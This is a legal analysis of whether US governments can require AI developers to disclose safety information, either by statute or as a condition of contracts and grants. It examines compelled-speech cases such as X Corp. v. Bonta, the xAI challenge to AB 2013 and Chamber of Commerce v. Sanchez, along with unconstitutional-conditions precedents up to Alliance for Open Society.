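# Government purchasing and funding conditions as a way to obtain safety information from AI developers

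## Three ways for a government to obtain AI safety information

A government depends largely on the company that built an AI system to learn how dangerous the system might be. The company ran the tests, recorded what went wrong and knows which models it has not yet released. Governments in the United States have three main ways to obtain this information. A legislature can order developers to disclose it. An agency can buy AI products and require disclosure in the contract. Or the government can fund a developer, with money or something else of value, and make disclosure a condition of the funding.

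A government can order AI developers to disclose safety information, or it can buy from them or fund them on the condition that they disclose it. An order is a mandate, a legal duty that applies to every company the law describes, whether or not the company takes anything from the government. A mandate has wider reach than a disclosure condition, which binds only companies that want the benefit enough to accept the term. A condition has a legal advantage, because a company that signs a contract has, at least on paper, agreed to disclose. Courts have blocked several state disclosure mandates in recent years as compelled speech, meaning speech required by the government, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts.

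The benefits come in a few legal forms. Under a contract, the government pays for goods or services for its own use, such as an agency's chatbot subscription. A grant is money the government gives for a public purpose, such as AI safety research, without buying a product for itself. An in-kind benefit is help other than money, such as time on a publicly owned supercomputer.

### What the information is, and who receives it

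Developers already publish some of what governments want. A system card, or model card, describes a model's training, test results, known risks and safeguards. Dangerous-capability test results show how well a model does at tasks that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone grow a pathogen or break into a computer network. Incident reports describe failures in testing or in use, such as the theft of a trained model's files or a model getting around its restrictions. A safety plan, which many companies call a frontier safety framework, sets out which risks the company will test for and what it will do if a model poses them. Facts about unreleased models are probably the hardest to get, since outsiders may not know a model exists until the company announces it.

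State legislatures have begun to require developers to disclose some of this information. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risk. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements. A separate California law, AB 2013, covers training data, and a bill in the US House of Representatives would have the Federal Trade Commission set national training-data rules.

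It matters a lot to a court whether a law requires developers to disclose facts or judgments. The share of hacking tasks that a model completed is a fact, while a statement that the remaining risk is acceptable or a forecast of what the model might enable next year is a judgment. System cards contain both, often in the same paragraph, and safety plans consist largely of judgments about which dangers deserve attention.

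A developer can publish a test result or give it to an agency that promises to keep it confidential. Publication lets customers and outside researchers check the company's account. A confidential report can include details that nobody should publish, such as the exact step of a weapons protocol on which a model was useful, and it mostly protects trade secrets. Under California's SB 53, large developers publish their frameworks, but incident reports and summaries of the risks from models in internal use go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law.

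### How courts review compelled speech

The First Amendment bars the government from restricting the freedom of speech, and courts read it to also protect the right of people and companies not to speak. When a company challenges a disclosure law, the court first picks a level of scrutiny, which determines how strong a reason the government needs and how closely the law must fit that reason. This choice often decides the case. Sokhansanj and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, describe the levels relevant here.

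A law that dictates what someone must say is by default subject to strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. If a less restrictive alternative would serve that interest, the government must use it instead.

Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to regulations of commercial speech, using the test from the Supreme Court's 1980 *Central Hudson* decision. The government must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest and be no more extensive than necessary. States have won some cases under this test and lost others.

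The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, the government may compel a commercial disclosure that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" if it is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive when courts apply this test.

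A state defending an AI disclosure law must therefore show that the speech is commercial and that *Zauderer* rather than *Central Hudson* governs it. The first is harder to show than it sounds. At its core, commercial speech is speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction. In close cases, courts also ask whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. A system card only partly fits these criteria, because it concerns a particular product but is not much of an advertisement, and a developer has little economic reason to publish the most unfavorable parts of it.

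The second argument became harder in 2018 with *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*). California had required crisis pregnancy centers, which generally oppose abortion, to post notices, including one telling patients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to that notice, partly because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Before *NIFLA*, courts had usually treated factual disclosures by businesses as easy *Zauderer* cases. Companies can now argue that even a true disclosure is too controversial for the lighter test.

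It is unclear how far that opening extends. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a local rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from phones carried in a pocket. Later panels of the same court threw out cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that neither warning involved a heated political dispute. These later rulings should concern anyone drafting AI safety disclosures, given how much experts disagree about the risks of advanced AI.

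### Reports that call for a view

The most awkward precedent for AI disclosure mandates concerns a California social media law. AB 587, passed in 2022, required large platforms to report twice a year to the state's Attorney General. Each report had to say whether the company's terms of service defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment, foreign political interference and, after an amendment, drug distribution. It also had to include any definitions, the policies for each category and the number of posts flagged and removed. Penalties ran up to $15,000 per violation per day. X Corp., the owner of X, sued, but a district judge applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law.

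The Ninth Circuit reversed in September 2024. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) held for the panel that the reports on these categories were not commercial speech. They were not advertisements, and the company had no economic motive to write them. They also did more than state the terms on which a platform deals with its users, because they conveyed the company's opinions on contested political subjects. The reporting requirement was therefore subject to strict scrutiny, and the state did not argue that it could survive. The panel suggested narrower options, such as requiring a company to disclose whether it moderates certain categories without requiring it to define them, but did not promise that such a law would be valid.

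The panel rejected three defences of AB 587 that a state would probably also raise for an AI law. California argued that AB 587 was merely a transparency measure, and Smith answered that the question was "transparency into what?" California also argued that companies only had to report policies they already had, but the panel found that this did not determine what kind of speech the reports were. The district court had reasoned that the reports might help people decide whether to use a platform. The panel replied that some users would also want to know the political affiliations of a company's managers, but a law forcing the company to reveal them would not make that information commercial speech.

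A safety plan is also an existing company policy on a contested subject. After *X Corp.*, a state cannot defend a duty to publish one just because the company has already written it. The state has better arguments, since a plan describes how a company tests its own product, and whether a model can help make nerve gas is a more technical question than what counts as hate speech. The panel also did not rule on all of AB 587. X Corp. did not appeal over the duty to post its terms of service, and the judges did not decide whether California could require a description of how a platform enforces those terms.

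Keeping reports confidential does not by itself solve the First Amendment problem. Three weeks before *X Corp.*, the same three judges ruled in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024) on a California law meant to protect children online, and kept in place part of an injunction against it. The law required online businesses to write reports on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material, and on how they would reduce that risk. The court said this "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State" (quoted in a commentary from the think tank AEI). The state had stressed that the reports stayed confidential, but the panel replied that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government will read the compelled speech. It relied on a 2021 Supreme Court decision against a rule that made charities give California the names of their major donors.

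Sending a report to an agency in confidence can weaken the state's argument that the report is commercial speech. Courts treat many product disclosures as commercial because they inform buyers, and a report kept in an agency's files does not. If the agency is buying the product, though, the report does inform a buyer. *X Corp.* lists contract negotiations among the kinds of speech that the Ninth Circuit has treated as commercial.

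### The first ruling on an AI disclosure statute

AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their rough size, whether they include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to stop the state from enforcing the law against it. Its two main claims were that the law forces it to speak and that the law takes trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

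On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in California, refused to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the order at length. Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they give people information for choosing between AI models. A customer might want to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. xAI had argued that California really wanted to influence the output of the company's models, but Bernal found nothing in the statute to support that.

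Judge Bernal "might be inclined" to find the summaries factual and uncontroversial, which would favor the lightest test, *Zauderer*. But the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising, so Bernal applied *Central Hudson*. Under that test, xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but an injunction required a likelihood. xAI could still change the result with evidence that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the law demands more than transparency requires. The trade-secret claim failed at this stage because xAI had pleaded it too generally. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the company had not identified its secrets precisely enough to separate them from common knowledge in the field.

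xAI appealed. On November 18, 2026 it asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse, and ten days later the court had not published a decision, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported. Bernal's reasoning has a soft spot. It leans on the usefulness of the summaries to customers, and *X Corp.* holds that usefulness to customers is not enough to make speech commercial. California's best reply is that a dataset is part of the product in a way that a manager's politics are not.

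That reply looks stronger since November 9, when a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled on California's climate disclosure laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the holdings. The state may, for now, require large companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The majority treated these figures as commercial speech because they are factual, concern the company's own operations and bear on investors' decisions. It applied intermediate scrutiny and left open whether the *Zauderer* standard would apply. It found emissions from a company's suppliers and customers too remote from the company's own business to count as commercial speech, and concluded that the duty to report them probably fails strict scrutiny.

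A companion law, SB 261, required companies to report the financial risks they face from climate change. The majority found all of it probably unconstitutional. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), another law firm's account, the court reasoned that companies would have had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should shape their strategy. The court distinguished these subjective judgments on a politically contested subject from a record of past emissions.

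If other courts make the same distinction for AI, a mandate to report scores on specified tests, or the number and type of safety incidents, has a fair chance of being upheld. An order to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk, or to report what other companies do with a model, looks vulnerable. The vulnerable disclosures include much of what a safety regulator would most like to read. These predictions are inferred from a climate case, and the inference is shaky in places. The ruling is preliminary, one judge dissented in part, and further review is possible.

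### What the company's agreement changes

*Sanchez* is also relevant to the other routes. According to Morrison Foerster, SB 261 failed strict scrutiny partly because California had less restrictive ways to get the information, such as incentives for voluntary disclosure. A contract or grant with a disclosure condition is a kind of incentive. But the court did not say that every such incentive would be lawful, and a company may have little practical choice but to accept the condition if the contract makes up much of its revenue.

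Consent to a condition may remove the compelled-speech problem, reduce it, or only change its form. One argument is that consent removes the problem because a developer free to turn down the money has not been forced to say anything. A more cautious view is that consent only reduces it, because a government has good reasons to ask about a product it is buying or a project it is funding, but those reasons don't extend to the rest of the company's business. The sceptical view is that the dispute becomes one about whether the government may attach this condition to this benefit. A court could then strike the term down as an unconstitutional condition, even though the government was free to offer no benefit at all.

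## When a condition on a government benefit violates free speech

The view that a company's agreement removes the compelled-speech problem rests on an argument much older than AI. In 1892 Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, used it against a policeman whom the mayor of New Bedford had fired for political activity. The man might have a right to talk politics, Holmes wrote, but he had "no constitutional right to be a policeman". Lawyers call this the greater-includes-the-lesser argument. For an AI developer it would run as follows:

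1. The government has no duty to buy a developer's model or fund its research, so it may refuse.
2. Refusing outright is a greater power than offering a deal with a condition attached, since a refusal leaves the developer with nothing.
3. Whoever holds a greater power also holds the lesser powers within it.
4. A developer that dislikes the condition can turn the deal down, and is then no worse off than if the government had never offered one.

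The government could then attach any condition, including one requiring the company to publish statements that no legislature could order it to make.

The first premise is right. The second and third mistakenly treat a conditional offer as a smaller version of a refusal, when it is a different kind of act. A city that opens its swimming pool only to people who voted for the mayor gains influence over how residents vote, which it would not gain by closing the pool to everyone. The comparison in the fourth premise is wrong. Residents who voted the other way are no worse off than if the city had no pool, but they are worse off than their neighbors because of how they voted.

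### Two cases that rejected the argument

The Supreme Court's *Speiser v. Randall* (1958) concerned a California property-tax exemption for veterans of the Second World War. In 1954 the state added an oath to the application form, requiring applicants to declare that they did not advocate overthrowing the government by force or supporting a foreign government in a war against the United States. Two veterans struck out the oath, and the tax assessors refused them the exemption for that reason alone. The assessors argued that an exemption was a "privilege" or "bounty", so denying it could not infringe speech. Justice William Brennan, writing for the Court, rejected this argument because denying an exemption to people who engage in certain speech deters them just as a fine would.

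The holding was narrower. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that California could deny the exemption to people whose advocacy was criminal, and struck down only the requirement that veterans prove they were not such people. Even after a veteran signed the California oath, the assessor could still demand proof, and a knowingly false declaration was a felony. Brennan reasoned that someone who bears the burden of proof will also give up lawful speech that might be mistaken for criminal advocacy. This part of *Speiser* is relevant to certifications, the signed statements that agencies often require from contractors and grantees.

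The general principle came from the Supreme Court's *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972). Robert Sindermann taught government at a Texas junior college on a series of one-year contracts. As president of a teachers' association, he testified before the state legislature, and he publicly supported making the college a four-year school, a change its Board of Regents opposed. In 1969 the Regents let his contract lapse. They issued a press release accusing him of insubordination but gave him no official reasons and no hearing.

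The Supreme Court held that Sindermann could bring a free speech claim even though he had no contractual right to another year. A government may deny someone a benefit for any number of reasons, but not on a basis that infringes constitutional rights, "especially, his interest in freedom of speech". Otherwise it could use the benefit to obtain a result that it "could not command directly", a phrase the Court took from *Speiser*. The case went back to the trial court, where Sindermann still had to prove that the Regents dropped him because of what he said.

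After *Perry*, a developer with no right to a government contract can still object to the reason for losing one. But California was not paying veterans to speak, and Sindermann's testimony to legislators was not part of the teaching he was paid for. Cases are harder when the government's money would pay for the speech in dispute.

### Refusing to pay for speech

Taxation With Representation, a nonprofit that campaigned on tax policy, wanted its donors' gifts to be tax-deductible. The tax authorities refused because the group planned to do substantial lobbying, which charities that receive deductible gifts may not do. The group relied on *Speiser*, but the Supreme Court ruled against it unanimously in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983). Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that a tax deduction works much like a cash grant. A group that lobbies with deductible gifts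 is therefore asking the public to cover part of the cost, and Congress may decline to pay.

The group could also keep its subsidy and still lobby by running two organisations, one that received deductible gifts and did not lobby, and one that lobbied with non-deductible donations. The tax authorities apparently required only that the two be separately incorporated and keep adequate records. Three justices, in a concurrence by Harry Blackmun, thought the restriction would have been unconstitutional without this option. The Supreme Court added that the case would be different if Congress had given subsidies in a way that aimed to suppress "dangerous ideas". The Court accepted that veterans' groups could lobby with deductible gifts, because their privilege did not depend on what they said.

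In *FCC v. League of Women Voters of California* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a law that barred public radio and television stations from broadcasting editorials if they took grants from the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributes federal money. The Court struck the ban down by five votes to four because stations had no way to separate their editorializing from their federal funding. A station that got only 1% of its income from the grants could not editorialize even with private money. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that the law would plainly have been valid if Congress had let stations set up affiliates to editorialize with non-federal funds.

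Rehnquist, who had written *Regan*, dissented. He thought Pacifica, the broadcaster that had sued, was trying to escape a bargain it had made. The grants paid for salaries, training and equipment, which supported everything a station broadcast, including editorials. In his view, nobody could isolate the cost of an editorial, so the only way to avoid subsidizing editorials was to ban them at subsidized stations. The affiliate option solves only part of this problem, since an affiliate that borrows the station's studio still gains from the grant. The same problem would arise at an AI developer, where the same researchers and computers may serve both a government project and a commercial model.

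The current form of the rule comes from *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991). Title X is a federal program that funds family-planning clinics. Regulations issued in 1988 barred funded projects from counselling patients about abortion as a method of family planning or referring them for one, and required clinics to keep any abortion work separate. The Supreme Court upheld the regulations by five votes to four. Chief Justice Rehnquist distinguished the organisation that received the grant from the project the grant paid for. The regulations limited the project but left the organisation free to perform abortions and campaign for abortion rights elsewhere. An unconstitutional condition, by contrast, binds the recipient outside the funded program. The Court based its decision in *Alliance for Open Society* (2013), a case about AIDS funding, on this distinction.

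*Rust* also let the government's terms cover some private money. Title X clinics had to contribute their own funds to each project, and they objected that the rules therefore restricted privately funded speech. The Supreme Court answered that a clinic could decline the grant, and that accepting it meant consenting to restrictions on the matching funds. If that reasoning holds for AI, the terms of a publicly funded project also cover the staff and computing power a developer adds to it.

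### Who decides what the program is

The weak point in *Rust* is that the government itself describes the program. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Employing the Anti-Leveraging Test to Effectively Protect Grantee Speech* gives the hypothetical example of medical research grants offered only to institutions that supported Israel's war in Gaza. The government could describe the grants as having two purposes, medical research and speech in support of the war. The condition would then fall inside the program by definition. An agency could likewise describe its purchase of a chatbot as a program to buy software and to inform the public about AI risk.

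The Court confronted this problem in *Legal Services Corp. v. Velazquez* (2001). The Legal Services Corporation distributes federal money for lawyers who represent poor people. From 1996 these lawyers could help a client claim welfare benefits but could not argue that a welfare law was itself invalid, and had to withdraw if the question came up. The government argued that this restriction merely defined its program. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for a majority of five, replied that if Congress could always defend a condition that way, the First Amendment would become an exercise in semantics. He objected that the lawyers spoke for their clients, not for the government, and that the rule distorted the courts' work by keeping valid arguments from judges.

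Kennedy distinguished *Rust* by treating the Title X doctors as delivering the government's own message, though he conceded that *Rust* had not explicitly relied on that reasoning. Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, thought the two cases were indistinguishable. Scalia had a point, since the clinic doctors were advising their patients much as the lawyers were advising their clients. *Velazquez* still matters for disclosure terms, because a developer's safety report is normally the developer's own account, not the agency's message.

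A government has more freedom to set conditions when it awards scarce money by merit. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court reviewed a 1990 amendment that required the Endowment, a federal arts funder, to judge grant applications on artistic excellence while taking into account "general standards of decency and respect" for the public's diverse beliefs and values. Karen Finley and three other performance artists challenged the clause. FIRE's case summary, *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley*, says the Court held the clause "facially valid", meaning that it could be applied constitutionally in at least some cases.

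Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion read the clause as advice about what to consider, and reasoned that nobody can pick the best art without judging its content. She left open whether an agency could use grants to punish disfavored viewpoints. Scalia concurred only in the result, reasoning that the clause did discriminate by viewpoint but that the government may do that with its own money. The vote was 8–1, but Bloom, in the law review article *NEA v. Finley*, calls the ruling a decision "in search of a rationale". On O'Connor's reasoning, an agency that can fund ten AI safety projects out of two hundred applications can probably favor those that promise to share more of their results. The ruling gives less support to an agency that wants to exclude a company from benefits open to everyone else.

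*United States v. American Library Association* (2003) is the hardest case to square with the distinction between conditions on a program and conditions on a recipient. Congress had required public libraries that took federal internet subsidies to install filters that blocked obscene images and child pornography, and that kept minors from other harmful material. The Court upheld the law 6–3 without a majority opinion. Rehnquist wrote for four justices that Congress could insist that its money be used for the purposes it had authorized, and that libraries could offer unfiltered access without the subsidy. Yet, as Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out in dissent, a library that took any of this money had to filter every computer with internet access, including those bought with other funds, which looks a lot like a condition on the recipient. The requirement may have survived because the plurality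 thought that filtering did not violate library users' rights, and because librarians could unblock a site for an adult who asked.

### Conditions that could have been orders

A funding condition can extend any distance beyond the funded program without violating free speech if Congress could impose the same duty directly by law. Many law schools restricted military recruiters on campus because they objected to the armed forces' policy on gay service members. Congress responded with the Solomon Amendment, which required universities to give military recruiters the same access as other employers or lose federal funds from a long list of agencies. Even if only the law school refused, the whole university lost the money. A group of law schools sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against them 8–0 in *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights, Inc.* (2006), usually called *FAIR*.

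Chief Justice John Roberts held that a funding condition cannot be unconstitutional if the government could constitutionally impose the same duty directly. Congress could have ordered universities to admit recruiters, because the order would mainly regulate what schools do, not what they say. The Supreme Court therefore did not have to decide when a condition stops being a "reasonable" choice, and it did not consider whether this condition was limited to a funded program. The condition reached further than that, because a university could lose its transport research money over how its law school treated recruiters.

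The law schools also complained of compelled speech, because a school that emailed students about other employers' visits had to do the same for military recruiters. Roberts agreed that even a compelled statement of fact, such as when and where a meeting will be held, gets First Amendment scrutiny, but he found that these emails were incidental to a rule about access. A contract term that requires a developer to let government testers use its model would resemble the Solomon Amendment more closely than one that requires the developer to write an assessment of its own risks.

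The rule in *FAIR* does not seem to be limited to the military. The sentence that states it does not mention the military, and the precedent Roberts cited for it was *Speiser*, a tax case. Some lawyers still read *FAIR* as a military case because Roberts stressed how far courts defer to Congress on raising armies. The Volokh Conspiracy disagrees, arguing that Roberts had to discuss the government's interest for a separate part of the opinion, on expressive conduct.

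A funding condition may be constitutional even if Congress could not impose the same requirement directly. One sentence in *FAIR* suggests that the Solomon Amendment would have been unconstitutional if Congress could not have required access directly, but as a general principle this would contradict *Rust*. In *Rust*, the Court let Congress forbid discussion of abortion inside a funded project, although Congress presumably could not forbid every doctor in the country to discuss it.

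### What a court should ask, and in what order

The Supreme Court has never set out a full sequence of questions for these cases, but its decisions suggest one. The first question, from *FAIR*, is whether the government could constitutionally impose the same requirement directly. It has to come first because, if the answer is yes, the condition does not violate free speech and the remaining questions are unnecessary.

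1. Could the government impose the same duty by law without violating the First Amendment? If so, the condition raises no separate free speech problem.
2. If not, does the condition cover only the funded program, or also what the recipient says elsewhere and with other money?
3. If it reaches further, can the recipient separate the two, for instance through an affiliate, at a tolerable cost?
4. If the condition stays inside the program, is the official description of the program genuine? A court would look for signs that the government is punishing a viewpoint, as *Finley* warned, or distorting the work it funds, as in *Velazquez*.
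5. If the condition fails on these points, does the government have a strong enough reason of its own, as funder or buyer, to justify it?

The last question matters even though a condition reaches it only if a mandate would have failed, because a funder can have interests that a regulator lacks. In *League of Women Voters*, the government argued that publicly funded stations might become propaganda outlets or seem to speak for the state. The Supreme Court took these interests seriously but found the ban far broader than they required. For some contractors, courts answer the last question with Pickering balancing, a test that originated in cases about public employees.

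Whether the government can make AI disclosure a condition of a contract or grant depends partly on whether it could mandate the same disclosure directly. If the Ninth Circuit upholds California's training-data law against xAI's challenge, a federal contract term requiring the same summary should be safe from a free speech challenge in that circuit, whatever the contract is for. The developer's consent matters most for disclosures that courts have been unwilling to let states order, such as forecasts and judgments about risk. An agency that wants those has to rely on its position as a buyer or funder, so it must keep the request closely related to the product or project it is paying for.

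### Why a condition might be wrong

Courts have been clearer about where the line falls than about why it falls there. The most intuitive explanation is coercion, as *Speiser*'s comparison with a fine suggests. Some offers put so much pressure on people that their consent means little. To tell a coercive threat from a welcome offer, however, a court has to know what the recipient's position would otherwise have been, which is called the baseline problem. Suppose a developer earns a large share of its income from federal agencies, and the agencies announce that they will renew its contracts only if it publishes a risk assessment. This is a threat if the baseline is the company's position last year, but an offer if the baseline is a world in which the government never bought AI.

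In 1984, the law professor Seth Kreimer proposed three possible baselines for judging whether a condition is a threat: what the person received in the past, what the government gives to others in the same position, and what it would do if it could not impose the condition. These can give different results. The first doesn't help a first-time bidder, who has no earlier contracts to compare with. Under the third, an agency that requires a risk assessment is making a threat if it would otherwise buy the model without one, but not if it would otherwise decline to buy.

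Courts have seldom found coercion in spending cases, and the main example involves states. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that Congress had coerced the states by making them expand Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, or risk losing all their existing Medicaid money. According to *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* (2026), a law review article, it remains unclear whether the problem was the amount of money, the share a state could lose or the link between a new condition and an old program. A coercion test could have odd results for companies, because the same clause might be lawful for a developer with billions in private revenue but unlawful for a start-up that depends on federal grants.

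Another explanation is that a condition violates free speech when it is unrelated to the benefit. Courts already require some connection when Congress attaches conditions to its spending. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21 because the condition served safe travel. This approach suits a government buyer that asks about the product it is buying, and it explains much of the discomfort with the oath in *Speiser*. But the answer depends on how broadly one describes the benefit's purpose, which is a problem in *Rust* too. In her 1989 article *Unconstitutional Conditions*, Kathleen Sullivan objected that relatedness is also a poor guide to harm. For example, the counseling ban in *Rust*, decided two years later, was closely related to family planning but still kept doctors from discussing a lawful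 option.

Sullivan's own explanation focused on the balance of power rather than the individual bargain. By attaching conditions to its benefits, a government can gain control over areas of life that the Constitution leaves to citizens. It can favor people who comply over those who do not, and it puts the most pressure on those who depend most on its help. Sullivan would have courts apply strict scrutiny to any condition whose main purpose or effect is to push people to exercise a basic liberty the way the government prefers. That test would cover many conditions the Court has upheld, probably including those in *Rust*.

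Richard Epstein had reached a related conclusion in 1988 using economics. He argued that a state should face limits on its bargains that private parties do not, because it has monopoly power and can deal with people one at a time. Each person may gain by accepting a condition that leaves everyone worse off if they all accept it. AI developers could be in that position if each signed an intrusive term mainly to avoid losing a contract to a rival. But the federal government is one of many customers for a chatbot, so the monopoly argument is weaker here than for, say, a license to use the roads.

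Mitchell Berman's *Coercion Without Baselines* (2001) tried to avoid the baseline problem by defining coercion according to whether the government would act wrongly if it carried out its threat. Withholding money to punish speech is wrong even when nobody has a right to the money, but withholding it because the purchase no longer serves its purpose is not. This test fits *Speiser*, *Perry* and *Regan* well, and an agency can use it. If officials would refuse to buy a model without its test results only because they could not judge whether it was safe to use, they are not penalizing silence. If they would willingly use the model without the results and want them for the sake of public debate, the refusal looks more like a penalty. Officials' motives are hard to prove, because agencies can give acceptable reasons for conditions they wanted for other reasons.

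Philip Hamburger's *Purchasing Submission* (2021) makes the most sweeping criticism. Hamburger accepts that consent often lets a government impose restrictions it could not otherwise impose. But he argues that the limits on its power come from the people as a whole, who adopted the Constitution, so no single recipient can waive them by signing a contract. He also objects that conditions let agencies regulate without passing a law or going to court. Judges have not adopted so broad a view. In *Rust*, the Supreme Court treated the freedom to decline a grant as an answer to at least some First Amendment claims. It had already rejected a private college's objection to federal anti-discrimination terms on that ground in *Grove City College v. Bell* (1984).

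### Whether there is one doctrine

Cass Sunstein argued in 1990 that the search for a general theory of conditions on government benefits was a mistake. He thought a court should ask what the particular right protects and whether the government has a good enough reason to burden it, since conditions on speech and conditions on property raise different concerns. The case law fits his view better than it fits any unified theory. When Congress funds states, courts ask whether a condition is clear, related to the program and not coercive. When a city demands land in return for a building permit, courts ask whether the demand is connected to the building's effects and roughly proportionate to them. In speech cases, they ask mainly about the scope of the program. A lawyer who relies on a land-use precedent to defend an AI disclosure term may therefore fail to persuade a court.

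Who imposed the condition may also matter. The leading speech precedents concern conditions that Congress wrote or that agencies adopted under power Congress delegated. Since 2025 the Trump administration has imposed many conditions through executive orders, letters and proposed settlements, and trial courts have disagreed about whether these precedents apply. *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* describes how the law firm WilmerHale challenged an executive order partly as an unconstitutional condition on federal contracts. The Justice Department replied that the limits on Congress's spending power did not apply to an executive order, and the district court agreed on that point. Other courts have applied precedents about statutes to executive action without comment.

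The article proposes that courts look more closely at executive conditions that come from officials who do not normally run the program, or that are repeated across many unrelated programs. Courts would then be less suspicious of a disclosure term that a procurement office wrote for its own AI purchases than of a White House demand that every contractor and grantee publish the same statement. The article also warns against too much scrutiny, because agencies negotiate terms every day and could not run their programs if a judge had to review each one.

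## The Alliance for Open Society decisions of 2013 and 2020

Most of the U.S. Supreme Court's cases on funding conditions concerned bans on speech. Clinics could not counsel patients about abortion, broadcast stations could not editorialize, and charities could not lobby. A disclosure condition instead requires the recipient to say something. The leading precedent on conditions that require speech is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013), a dispute over U.S. funding to fight AIDS that returned to the Court in 2020.

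In 2003 Congress passed the Leadership Act, which authorized billions of dollars for nongovernmental organizations working against HIV/AIDS abroad. The act set 29 objectives for the government's strategy, from treating patients to training health workers. Congress also found that the sex industry helped spread the disease and declared that the United States should aim to eradicate prostitution.

Two terms in the act, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, dealt with prostitution. One barred anyone from using the money to promote or advocate the legalization or practice of prostitution or sex trafficking. The other, which the Court called the Policy Requirement and critics called a pledge, denied money to any group without "a policy explicitly opposing prostitution and sex trafficking". In 2004 Congress exempted the World Health Organization, United Nations agencies and two other international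 bodies from this requirement. In the same section, Congress also protected groups from having to endorse or join any program to which they had a religious or moral objection.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) put the pledge into their award documents. Under HHS's *Organizational Integrity of Entities Implementing Programs and Activities Under the Leadership Act* (2020), recipients had to agree that they were opposed to prostitution and sex trafficking "because of the psychological and physical risks they pose", and so had to endorse the government's reason as well as its position.

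Two American groups, the Alliance for Open Society International and Pathfinder International, sued in 2005, when the Bush administration began applying the pledge to American organisations. Other aid groups later joined the suit. The plaintiffs' work ranged from reducing drug injection in Central Asia to promoting safer sex in India. They did not promote prostitution but wanted to stay neutral about it. They feared that the pledge would alienate some host governments, make it harder to work with prostitutes and force them to censor what they said at privately funded conferences.

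The plaintiffs did not challenge the spending ban. It burdened a neutral group very little, and because it covered only federal money, it would have been hard to challenge under *Rust*. According to *The Supreme Court — Leading Cases* (2013), a Harvard Law Review comment, the government replied that the Alliance could decline the funds if it disliked the terms.

### The 2013 ruling

The Court struck down the pledge for the American groups by six votes to two, with Justice Elena Kagan not taking part. Chief Justice Roberts began by reasoning that a law directly ordering private groups to oppose prostitution would plainly violate the First Amendment. The government therefore could not rely on *FAIR*, which allows funding conditions that Congress could lawfully impose as direct orders. It had to show that attaching the pledge to funding made the requirement constitutional.

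Roberts accepted that a recipient who objects to a condition should normally decline the money, even when the condition affects its speech. But he distinguished conditions that specify which activities Congress wants to fund, which Congress may impose, from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the program. According to the summary of the Congressional Research Service's *Restrictions on the Speech of Recipients of Federal Funds* (2013), the decision leaves the government wide latitude over the message that federal money conveys inside a program but no control over speech outside it.

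Roberts then asked what the pledge added to the spending ban. The government conceded that the ban alone kept federal money from promoting prostitution, so the pledge had to have some further effect. It made each recipient adopt the government's view as its own, which also limited what the recipient could say outside the grant. A group cannot declare its opposition to prostitution while spending federal money and then claim neutrality "on its own time and dime". The pledge therefore went beyond defining the program, which a valid condition may do, and defined the recipient.

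Unlike the restriction in *Rust*, a pledge limits what a funding recipient can say elsewhere without contradicting itself. A doctor who says nothing about abortion at a federally funded clinic can consistently campaign for abortion rights that evening, but an organization that professes a belief to get funding cannot consistently deny that belief somewhere else.

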